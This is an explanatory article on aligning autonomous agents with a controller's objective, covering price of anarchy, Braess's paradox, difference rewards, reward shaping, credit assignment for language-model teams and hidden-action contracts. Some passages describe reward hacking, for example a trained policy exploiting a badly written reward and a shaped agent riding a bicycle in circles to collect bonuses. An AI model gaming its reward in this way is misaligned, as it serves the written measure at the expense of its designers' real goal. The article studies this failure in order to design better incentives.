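# Aligning autonomous agents with a central controller's objective: contracts, mechanism design and learning agents

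## What does it mean for agents to diverge from a controller's goal?

An agent is a person or program that chooses its own actions and pursues its own objective. In many systems, another party, the controller, is responsible for the result of the agents' actions. For example, a company depends on its employees, a road authority on drivers, and a network operator on the programs that route its traffic. The controller rates the behaviour of the whole system by a function called its global objective. Agents diverge from the controller's goal when the choices that suit each of them together produce a result that the controller rates lower than one it could have had by giving orders.

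Economists, who call the controller the principal, the planner or the designer, have studied the problem since the mid-twentieth century. Computer scientists took it up when they began building systems from many learning programs.

The Seven Pillars Institute's *Agency Theory* defines agency loss as the difference between the best possible outcome for the principal and the outcome of what the agent does. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling used a wider measure, which TheoryHub, an online catalogue of academic theories, lists under "agency costs". It includes the remaining loss, what the principal spends on monitoring, and what the agent spends on making itself trustworthy. The wider measure is useful for judging remedies, since a controller can reduce the loss and still spend more on supervision than it saves.

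### Policies, values and learning

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The local value function gives the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from a state s if it follows policy π:

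V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates an agent's values in a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. The left-hand cell, one step further away, has a value of about 0.857. Only the listed rewards enter the calculation, so if every step also wore down a floor that the controller had to repair, the agent's values and best policy would not change.

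Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error, without being given the probabilities. The agent acts on its current policy, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The learning algorithm compares the reward that followed an action with the reward it had predicted from that state. If the reward was higher than predicted, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make that action more likely in that state, and if it was lower, less likely. Where the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, a common form of the update is θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇log π(a|s), where G is the discounted reward that followed action a, b is the predicted reward, α is a small step size, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in state s. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever earns reward, and the controller's objective affects it only if someone has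 written that objective into the reward.

When there are several agents, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent's best response is the choice that maximises its own reward, given the rules and the others' behaviour. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

### Three sources of divergence

An agent's reward can leave out the effects of its actions on others. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example with two routers, each with one packet to send. Each router can use a shared link, which costs x³ in total when x packets cross it, or a private link, which costs 2 for a single packet. A packet sent alone costs 1 on the shared link and 2 on a private link, so both routers choose the shared link, and the total cost is 8. The total would have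 been 4 if both had used private links, and 3 if only one had.

One might blame ignorance here, since neither router knew what the other would do. But better information does not cure it. In their next example a router knows that y packets from elsewhere are already passing through node B, and it must send its own packet through B or through an empty node A. A shortest-path rule compares the delay of its own packet on the two routes. To minimise the total, the router should choose A whenever

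V_A(1) < (y + 1)·V_B(y + 1) − y·V_B(y)

where V is the delay per packet at a node with the given load. The right-hand side is the packet's own delay at B plus the extra delay it causes to the y packets already there. The shortest-path rule drops that second part, however good its information.

A controller may also be unable to see what an agent does, or may not know what the agent knows. The first problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a summary of contract theory for general readers, illustrates it with vehicle insurance. Full cover would be the best contract if everyone drove equally carefully whatever their cover, or if the insurer could observe every careless act. Neither is true, so drivers with full cover may take less care, and insurers therefore make drivers bear part of each loss.

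The second case is hidden information, or adverse selection. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes a seller and a buyer of a piano, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller gains by asking for slightly more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. The buyer offers less than it is worth to him for the same reason. If both valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when the piano is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than to the seller. A controller who wanted every worthwhile trade to happen would miss 5/32 of the possible gains, about 16 per cent.

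Finally, the written reward may not be the real goal. The Nobel summary gives the example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers may respond by spending too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which matter as much but are harder to measure. In machine learning, the corresponding failure is called reward hacking, and Garrido-Merchán compares the trained policy to a contractor maximising a badly written contract.

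These sources often occur together, but they are separate faults. A single agent has no other agents to harm, and an agent under complete surveillance can hide nothing. In both situations, a bad measure still does damage as long as pay or training depends on it.

### Pigou's two roads

Side-effects on others can cause large losses even when nothing is hidden and every agent's measure is accurate. The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. A great many drivers have to get from a suburb to a railway station. A long, wide road always takes 1 hour. A short, narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

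The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, and it is quicker whenever anyone is still on the wide one. So in equilibrium all the drivers take the narrow road, x rises to 1, and everyone travels for 1 hour.

Suppose instead that a controller assigns the routes and wants the lowest average travel time. With a share x on the narrow road, the average is

x·x + (1 − x)·1

Its derivative is 2x − 1, so the minimum lies at x = 1/2, where the average is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still spend an hour on the road and the other half now need only 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off. But this split will not hold by itself, because every driver on the wide road could switch to the narrow one and take 30 minutes. An extra car on the narrow road takes x hours itself and adds another x hours, summed over all the cars already there, so its driver counts only half of the full 2x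 hours.

The price of anarchy measures this kind of waste. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in 1999 as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 would mean that letting everyone choose freely causes no waste. On Pigou's roads, the average trip takes one hour at equilibrium and three quarters of an hour at best, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Agency loss in the same example is the difference between those two times, a quarter of an hour per driver.

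Agency loss and the price of anarchy can differ, because the price of anarchy usually takes the global objective to be the agents' total welfare. That objective suits a road authority, but a controller that wants revenue, for example, can suffer a large agency loss in a system whose price of anarchy is 1.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that in any network where the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, the total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum. A network of just two roads can reach this bound. Their proof is fairly involved, but there is a short one. Let a road with traffic x take ax + b hours, where a and b are not negative, and let f be the equilibrium traffic on each road and g the optimal traffic.

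1. Freeze all travel times at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a quickest route at those times, so moving the traffic to the optimal pattern cannot reduce the total. Hence Σ(af + b)f ≤ Σ(af + b)g.
2. Since (g − f/2)² is never negative, fg ≤ g² + f²/4. The right-hand side of step 1 is therefore at most Σ(ag + b)g + ¼Σ(af + b)f.
3. So the equilibrium cost is at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, and the ratio of the two is at most 4/3.

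An argument of this form also covers agents that never settle into an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán explains that the same bound applies to the average cost of no-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight goes to zero. In the long run, the average cost of a fleet of independently trained no-regret routing agents would be at most a third above the optimum. In Pigou's network, correctly trained independent learners produce 4/3 the cost of a central planner, so an engineer can check for that ratio before blaming the training.

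The 4/3 bound depends on travel times being linear. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then jams. Selfish drivers still all take it and still need an hour, while the best assignment now averages about 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. With x¹⁰⁰ the ratio is about 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent does. For such networks, Roughgarden and Tardos prove instead that selfish drivers' total travel time is never more than the optimal total for twice as much traffic. The 4/3 bound also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the tight bound for linear travel times rises to 5/2 when every player is a sizeable part of the traffic, so a few large agents can do worse than many tiny ones.

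These are all worst cases, and a real system may do much better. In a model of the roads of Sioux Falls, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) finds a price of anarchy of exactly 1 up to roughly 37,000 trips per hour. The price of anarchy then rises above 1 for intermediate traffic and falls back towards 1 as traffic becomes very heavy. Not every network follows this pattern. The same paper constructs a three-link network in which selfish routing is inefficient at every level of traffic.

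*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies the same measure to a platform that auctions users' requests to competing AI providers. Winners pay what they bid, so providers bid less than a request is worth to them, and the provider that values it most can lose to one that lowered its bid by less. At any equilibrium, the auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63.2 per cent) of the best possible welfare, and all of it if the bidders draw their values from the same distribution.

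### Braess's paradox

Adding capacity might help in Pigou's network, but the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that it can make travel times longer in other networks. Suppose two routes run from s to t. The upper route goes through v, with a narrow road (x hours) followed by a wide one (1 hour). The lower route goes through w, with the wide road first and the narrow road second. Traffic divides evenly and every driver needs 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours, which is also the best the network allows.

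Adding a link from v to w that takes no time to cross lengthens every driver's trip from 1.5 hours to 2. A driver at v can take the wide road to t in 1 hour, or cross to w and take the narrow road, which is never slower because it takes at most 1 hour even when full. By the same reasoning, taking the narrow road to v and then the link is never a slower way to reach w than the wide road. All the drivers therefore take the route s–v–w–t, which fills both narrow roads, and the trip takes 2 hours. The optimum is still 1.5 hours, so the ratio of actual to optimal travel time is again 4/3, the most that linear travel times permit.

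Wolpert and Tumer repeat the example with six travellers and less extreme numbers. Building the new road raises each traveller's cost from 83 to 92. For a single traveller on the empty network, the cost falls from 61 to 31, so anyone who tested the road with one car would have recommended building it.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites work that found the effect in internet routing, power grids and city drivers' routes. For learning agents, a new link corresponds to a new action. Garrido-Merchán concludes that if a group of self-interested learners does worse after its members gain more options, the training may be working properly. In that case, the larger set of actions has created a different game with a worse equilibrium.

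### The two positions of a controller

A controller's options for dealing with divergence depend on where the agents' objectives come from. The controller may write the agents' rewards itself, like an engineer who trains every program in a system. Or the agents may have interests of their own, in which case the controller can only pay them, charge them or bind them by rules.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, contrast an engineer with an antitrust regulator. The regulator has to add incentives to the goals that firms already have. For the engineer, they write, "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". They conclude that the engineer doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms for getting agents to tell the truth, because those mechanisms exist to manage goals that the designer did not choose.

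In Pigou's two-road example, suppose all the cars drive themselves and the road authority writes their reward. Without charging a toll, it can make each car count the narrow road as taking 2x hours instead of x, where x is the share of cars on that road. The cars then choose the narrow road only while 2x is below the 1 hour the other road takes, so the traffic splits in half and the average trip takes 45 minutes.

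With human drivers, the authority can charge a toll on the narrow road worth x hours of a driver's time. Drivers again compare 2x with 1, and the traffic again splits in half. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour driving and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the wide road spend an hour driving, so every driver bears the same total burden as before the toll. The whole gain of a quarter of an hour per driver goes to the authority as toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if the authority returns it to them. The authority also has to know what an hour is worth to drivers to set the toll, and some drivers may decide to stay at home.

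Wolpert and Tumer's routing paper treats tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal with a new one. This is mathematically correct, but a controller that faces outside agents can only use tolls.

The right remedy therefore depends on the controller's position. A controller that writes the agents' rewards must find ones under which self-interested agents also serve the global objective. It could use the difference reward, which gives each agent the value of the global objective minus the value it would have had without that agent's contribution. A controller that deals with outside agents needs contracts when it can't observe their actions and mechanisms when it can't observe their private information. Each payment costs the controller something, and the agents can refuse to take part. The platform that auctions requests to AI providers is in this position even though the bidders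 are programs, because other companies wrote the programs' objectives. A controller in either position can still choose a bad measure of its goal. One with full power over the rewards, for example, can train every agent to maximise the wrong quantity.

The theory for outside agents is the older of the two. In 1960 Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to one another or to a central office, and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to each set of messages. This definition let economists compare markets with any other institution they could describe. In 1972 he added the idea of incentive compatibility, which holds when each agent's best choice is to do or say what the designer wants. In 1979 Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell, working independently, studied hidden actions and concluded that an employer who sees only an imperfect measure of the work should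 tie pay to every outcome that carries information about what the employee did.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer came to the subject from engineering, at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. Their intended applications included satellite constellations and planetary rovers. They observed that scientists who study naturally occurring distributed systems mostly ask what global behaviour follows from given local rules. Wolpert and Tumer asked the inverse question of which local rewards would lead reinforcement learners, with little or no central control, to produce the global behaviour the designer wants.

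## Which rewards make agents serve the controller's goal?

When the controller sets every agent's reward, the obvious choice is to make the global objective each agent's reward. Researchers call this a team game. No agent can gain by harming the system, because any action that lowers the global objective also lowers its own reward. However, agents learn slowly in a team game. Each agent's reward also depends on what all the others did, so an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions helped.

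Suppose one of 100 agents has an action that would raise the global objective by 1. The other 99 are also experimenting, and each randomly raises or lowers the objective by about 1. Together they move it by about √99, or roughly 10. The agent has to average over several hundred trials of each action to reliably detect a difference of 1 in that noise, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of agents.

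### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert and Tumer therefore look for rewards with two properties. The first is that an agent can't raise its own reward by an action that lowers the global objective. Let a be the agent's action, o the actions of all the others, G the global objective and g the agent's reward. The reward is factored if, for any two actions a and a′ and any o,

g(a, o) ≥ g(a′, o) exactly when G(a, o) ≥ G(a′, o)

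Agents can fail to serve the global objective even when their rewards add up to it. The travel times of Pigou's drivers add up to the total travel time, yet the drivers all crowd onto the narrow road.

The second property is learnability. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define it as how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own action divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. A team game is factored, but its learnability falls as the system grows. A purely local reward, such as a driver's own travel time, is usually easier to learn from but may not be factored. According to Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is in general impossible to give every agent a factored reward that depends only on its own action, so the designer has to look for the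 most learnable of the factored rewards.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward subtracts from the global objective some quantity h that the agent's own action can't change:

U(a, o) = G(a, o) − h(o)

Any such reward is factored, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If the agent switches from a to a′ while the others keep to o, h(o) cancels, so U(a′, o) − U(a, o) = G(a′, o) − G(a, o).
2. The agent's reward therefore rises exactly when the global objective rises, and by the same amount.

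The choice of h affects only how easily the agent learns. A good h takes out most of the variation that the other agents cause. Wolpert and Tumer's usual choice is the Wonderful Life Utility, which they named after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees the world as it would have been without him. It replaces the agent's action by a fixed default c, often "absent" or "does nothing":

WLU(a, o) = G(a, o) − G(c, o)

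The Aristocrat Utility subtracts the average of G over all the actions a′ that the agent could have taken:

AU(a, o) = G(a, o) − E[G(a′, o)]

Suppose an agent has three actions, which would make G equal to 10, 6 and 2 given what the other agents do. With the third action as the default, the Wonderful Life Utility of the three actions is 8, 4 and 0. With the actions weighted equally, the Aristocrat Utility is 4, 0 and −4. Both rank the actions as G does. Under mild approximations, the Aristocrat Utility is the most learnable difference reward, but the average it subtracts can be hard to compute. The Wonderful Life Utility needs only one extra evaluation of G.

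This method yields the toll for Pigou's roads. Suppose n of 100 cars use the narrow road, so each trip on it takes n/100 hours. Those n cars spend n²/100 hours in total. Removing one would save (2n − 1)/100 hours, of which n/100 is that car's own trip and the rest is the delay it causes to others. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The 50th car on the narrow road adds 0.99 hours to the total and a 51st would add 1.01, so the cars split evenly. With many drivers, the delay to others becomes x, the same toll as before. Groves payments, which economists use to get truthful reports from outside agents, are based on the same subtraction.

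### The El Farol bar

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only if it isn't crowded. In the version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), each person decides every week whether to go, without consulting the others. Going has a positive value if attendance stays within a limit and a negative value if it doesn't, and staying at home has a value of 0. If most people predict a quiet night, they all go and the prediction is wrong.

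Wolpert and colleagues turned this into a test of rewards. In their experiment, 168 agents each picked one of seven nights every week. A night with x agents was worth x·e^(−x/6), and the global objective was the sum over the seven nights. A night was worth most with 6 agents, so there were four times as many agents as good places. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, updated the estimate for the night it had just attended, and picked nights with high estimates more often. All runs used the same learning algorithm and differed only in the reward.

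| Reward | What an agent receives on a night with x agents | Global objective in week 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | The night's value divided by x | 3.25 |
| Global objective | The summed value of all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Wonderful Life Utility | The night's value minus its value with x − 1 agents | 13.05 |

The highest possible value is about 13.2. Under the equal share, each agent on a night with x agents receives e^(−x/6). This reward falls as x grows, so agents keep moving to the emptiest night until each night has 24. A night with 24 agents is worth 0.44, while a night with 6 is worth 2.21.

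With the Wonderful Life Utility, 6 agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. No agent would gain by switching nights. The sixth agent on a six-agent night adds 0.03 to that night's value, and a seventh would reduce it by 0.03. On the night with 132 agents, one more or less makes practically no difference, so an agent there receives about 0 and would lose by moving. This arrangement is the best one by the controller's measure, though it leaves 132 agents in a packed bar. Human customers would hardly accept that, but the controller sets these agents' rewards.

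Agents rewarded with the global objective eventually reached the optimum. When all seven nights counted equally, they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents rewarded with the Wonderful Life Utility. When only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, about five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues calculate that the Wonderful Life Utility is about 11 times as learnable in this problem. It also requires less communication, since an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

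Similar gaps appear in other problems. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each choose a bin for one item, aiming to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, learners rewarded with the global objective used 7.84 bins on average, those rewarded with the Wonderful Life Utility used 3.52, and simulated annealing, a standard search method, used 6.00. Tumer and Wolpert had agents select a set of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Agents rewarded with the Aristocrat Utility did best, and their advantage over a simple search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices.

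### Packet routing

Wolpert and Tumer also tried the idea on simulated networks of five to eighteen routers, comparing two ways of choosing routes. In the first, every router followed the shortest-path rule, with up-to-date information about the load on every other router. In the second, each router learned from a version of the Wonderful Life Utility, which was the total cost of all traffic minus what that cost would have been without the packets going to the same destination. The learner simply looked up the most similar past situation and assumed the same result would follow.

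In these networks, adding a link can raise costs, as in Braess's paradox. In one of them, with two packets entering at one source and one at the other, the average cost per packet was 8.07 before the new link. The link raised it to 10.40 under shortest-path routing but lowered it to 7.88 under the Wonderful Life Utility. In a larger network under heavy traffic, new links raised the cost from 186.7 to 205.1 under shortest-path routing and from 187.4 to 191.6 under the Wonderful Life Utility, so the reward reduced the paradox there but did not remove it.

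These results depended partly on help that a real network might not provide. In about half of the decisions, the simulation replaced the learner's choice with one computed from full knowledge of all loads. Without this help, the learner did worse than shortest-path routing in the largest network. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the reward favors choices that serve the controller's goal, but weaker evidence that a simple learner can find those choices unaided.

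### Potential games and poor equilibria

Difference rewards also make the agents' game a potential game, which means that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. The proof above shows that the potential is G. If the agents have finitely many actions and switch one at a time, and only when they gain, G rises at every switch, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

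A potential game can still settle on a suboptimal outcome if its potential differs from the global objective. On Pigou's roads without a toll, for example, the drivers' choices minimise x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road (x = 1). The toll changes the potential to the average travel time, x² + (1 − x), so the drivers split evenly between the two roads.

Even with the right potential, the agents may settle on choices that aren't the best overall. Suppose two agents can each choose A or B. The global objective is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. If both have chosen B, neither will switch alone under any difference reward, because that would lower the objective from 6 to 0. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that a point no single agent can improve need not be the best one.

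One way to rule this out is to restrict the objective. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) pays agents according to the slope of a global loss with respect to their own actions. When the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, the game's only equilibrium is the optimum. Agents that all adjust at the same time also reach it if their steps are small enough. However, the planner has to know the loss function and be able to differentiate it. Actions also have to be continuous, so the method suits flows on a network better than choices between separate options.

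### What reward shaping leaves unchanged

A designer can also speed up learning through reward shaping, which means adding small rewards for progress. If the designer does this carelessly, the agent may collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) cites the example of an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers added rewards along the way, and it learned to ride in circles.

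Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. (This potential belongs to states and has nothing to do with potential games.) For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

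where γ is the agent's discount factor. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extras over a whole run:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term cancels with the next except −Φ(s₀), provided that Φ is bounded or the final state has potential 0. The total depends only on where the agent started, so riding in a circle earns nothing extra and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward of any other form changes the best policy in some environment.

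The same cancellation applies to each agent in a group while the others' policies stay fixed, so shaping doesn't change any agent's best responses. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the equilibria therefore stay the same. This means shaping can't repair a misaligned reward. If selfish drivers have only a bad equilibrium, shaping won't add a better one. But shaping does affect what agents try first, and Devlin and Kudenko showed in experiments that this can change which equilibrium they reach. In the game with A and B, a potential that draws both agents towards A could keep them from settling on B, though this isn't guaranteed.

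Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards in a problem related to the bar problem, where 100 agents choose among five sections of a beach that each suit 7 people. Agents given both settled 23.8 times faster than agents given difference rewards alone. However, the shaping potential assigned each agent to a section in an arrangement close to the known optimum. Much of the speed therefore came from the designers' knowledge.

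Their second problem shows that difference rewards aren't always the best choice. Four agents search a grid for four points of interest, and only the best view of each point counts. On a 100-by-100 grid, agents with local rewards did better than agents with difference rewards. The agents seldom got in each other's way, so local rewards were already nearly aligned with the controller's goal and gave a clearer signal. Adding a potential that drew agents away from the centre improved the difference-reward agents' performance by 196 per cent, and they then did best.

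### When other agents react

The proof that difference rewards are factored assumes that the other agents' actions don't change when one agent changes its own. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer) describes a case designed to violate this assumption. Each leader has two followers that always attend the bar on the night the leader chooses. The leader's Wonderful Life Utility replaces the leader's choice with the default but leaves the followers' choices unchanged, a combination that can never occur. With the least favourable objective, leaders that maximised this reward produced the system's worst possible result.

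The remedy was to treat each leader and its followers as one unit and replace all their actions together. At week 500, the program grouped the agents whose past choices had been most closely correlated, and the system soon reached the optimum. In general, the subtraction has to cover everything the agent's action affects, which the designer of a large system can often only estimate.

Running the system again with a different action would give the right answer directly, since the other agents would react as they actually do. Physical systems rarely allow this, so researchers in multi-agent credit assignment, the study of how much each agent contributed to a shared result, have mostly relied on predictions. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), a method from 2018, trains a central network called a critic to predict the reward for each combination of actions. It then subtracts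 the average prediction over the agent's alternative actions, which makes it a learned version of the Aristocrat Utility. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this critic by computing the difference directly from the reward function, or trains a network to estimate the reward if the function is unknown.

### Teams of language models

The same problem arises when several language models work as a team, for example when one writes a plan and another carries it out. The team gets a single score at the end, and the training method has to assign a value to each message. MAGRPO, a 2025 method, gives every message in a run the same score, as in a team game. Difference rewards are harder to apply here than in the bar example because each action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list.

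*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactual credit to stop agents from free-riding on their partners' work. Re-running long texts for every comparison would take too much computation, so it uses simpler baselines, such as the result when the second agent answers without the first one's message. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting a message also changes what the later agents read. This shifts the credit of all the messages an agent might have written at that point by the same amount. Their ranking stays correct, as a difference reward requires, but comparisons between different agents become unreliable.

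Chen and colleagues' method, C3, re-runs the team instead. It goes back to one message, samples several alternatives from the same model, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each. It can do this if the agents communicate only in text and the system records all of it, because the record then contains everything that determines what happens next. The credit for a message is its average final score minus the average score of the other alternatives. This is close to the Aristocrat Utility, and it avoids the problem with leaders and followers because the later agents respond to the new message.

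To test how accurate this credit is, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages by C3, with four continuations each, and compared the result with a ranking from 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69. Two separate rankings from 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score that could be expected in this test. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29.

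Better credit assignment also improved the team's performance. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of agents, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems. On the MATH500 test, the pair trained with C3 got 82.8 per cent right, against 74.5 per cent with MAGRPO and 69.3 per cent with a critic. On an easier test, GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4 per cent. C3's advantage also shrank when the agents could write longer answers. Across four tests, C3 then improved on the untrained model by 2.26 points and the critic by 1.17.

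Credit is harder to assign accurately in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and ranked the first agent's messages by each half. The agreement between the rankings was 0.64 in a team of two but only 0.01 in a chain of ten. It fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message hardly affected the final score in the longer chain, though the noise in each estimate also grew somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists C3's main limitation as the computation it needs, which grows with the length of the run and the number of messages. With a budget of eight runs per task, a team with five decision points can't try even two alternatives at each. Chen and colleagues mention an approach that needs less computation, *COSAC* (2026), which splits the team's score into a sum of individual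 contributions without scoring any new runs.

Re-running also requires a complete record. Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers tool results, memory and routing decisions if the system saves and restores them, and random events if the system can sample them again. It doesn't cover cases where an agent has changed something outside the system, such as a live database, because restoring the text doesn't restore the database. In those cases, the controller has to go back to predicting what each action was worth.

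## How can payments align an agent whose actions are hidden?

A controller that pays an outside agent, instead of writing its rewards, often can't observe the agent's work. Suppose a brand hires another company's AI agent to create an advertising campaign. The brand can see how the campaign performs, but a poor result could come from careless work or bad luck. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, discuss such a case and note that AI providers usually charge by subscription or by the token (a short piece of text). Either way, the provider earns the same whether the campaign succeeds or fails, whereas a contract ties the payment to the result.

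### The hidden-action model

The standard model comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*. In its simplest form, the agent has a finite list of actions:

1. The controller offers a contract that fixes a payment t(j) for every outcome j.
2. The agent chooses an action i, which costs it c(i). The controller doesn't see the choice.
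3. Outcome j follows with probability q(j|i). It is worth r(j) to the controller, which pays the agent t(j).

The agent expects to gain Σ q(j|i)t(j) − c(i), and the controller expects to keep Σ q(j|i)(r(j) − t(j)). The payments cancel when these two amounts are added, so the total depends only on the action. A contract can increase the total only by changing the agent's action.

A contract that gets the agent to take action i must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires action i to leave the agent at least as well off as any other action would. The participation constraint requires it to leave the agent at least as well off as rejecting the contract would. Many versions add limited liability, which rules out negative payments. Both sides know all the costs and probabilities, so only the agent's action is hidden from the controller.

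### The cheapest contract for each action

Economists often simplified the incentive constraint by checking only that the agent couldn't gain from slightly higher or lower effort. James Mirrlees showed that this shortcut is generally invalid, since the agent might still gain from a large change. Hart and Grossman therefore had the controller find, for each action, the contract that induces it at the lowest expected payment. The controller then picks the action that leaves it with the most after that payment.

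If the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payout, the first step is a linear program. The controller minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, which standard software does quickly. For action i, the program is:

minimise Σ q(j|i)t(j)

subject to Σ q(j|i)t(j) − c(i) ≥ Σ q(j|k)t(j) − c(k) for every other action k

and t(j) ≥ 0 for every outcome j

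The model needs no separate participation constraint because it assumes that the agent can do nothing at no cost and never has to pay. The agent therefore can't lose by accepting the contract.

Suppose success is worth 100 to the controller and failure is worth nothing. An agent that works succeeds with probability 0.8, at a cost of 10. An agent that shirks succeeds with probability 0.4, at no cost. Paying for failure would only make shirking more attractive, so the cheapest contract pays a bonus b for success and nothing otherwise. The incentive constraint is

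0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b

so b must be at least 25. At exactly 25 the agent is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does what the controller prefers, since a slightly larger bonus would settle the matter. The expected payment is 0.8 × 25 = 20. The controller keeps 60, and the agent gains 10 after its costs. Getting the agent to shirk takes no payment at all and leaves the controller with 40, so the controller offers the bonus.

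Now raise the cost of working to 21. The bonus has to be 52.5, and the controller would keep only 38.

| What the agent does | Bonus | Expected payment | Controller keeps | Agent gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a cost of 10 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Works at a cost of 21 | 52.5 | 42 | 38 | 21 | 59 |
| Shirks | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

At the higher cost, the controller prefers to let the agent shirk, although working would raise their combined payoff by 19. In this example the expected payment is always twice the cost of working, so the controller stops paying the agent to work once that cost exceeds 20. Working would still raise the combined payoff at any cost below 40.

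The same method handles longer lists. Dütting and colleagues give an example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. Doing nothing always produces 0. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs the agent 2 and produces 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The cheapest contract for moderate effort pays 1 on average and leaves the controller with 3. The cheapest contract for high effort pays 3 when the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise. It pays 2.5 on average and leaves the controller with 3.5, so the controller induces high effort.

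For some actions the program has no solution. This happens exactly when the agent could produce the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost by choosing randomly among other actions. No payment based on outcomes can then make the original action worth choosing.

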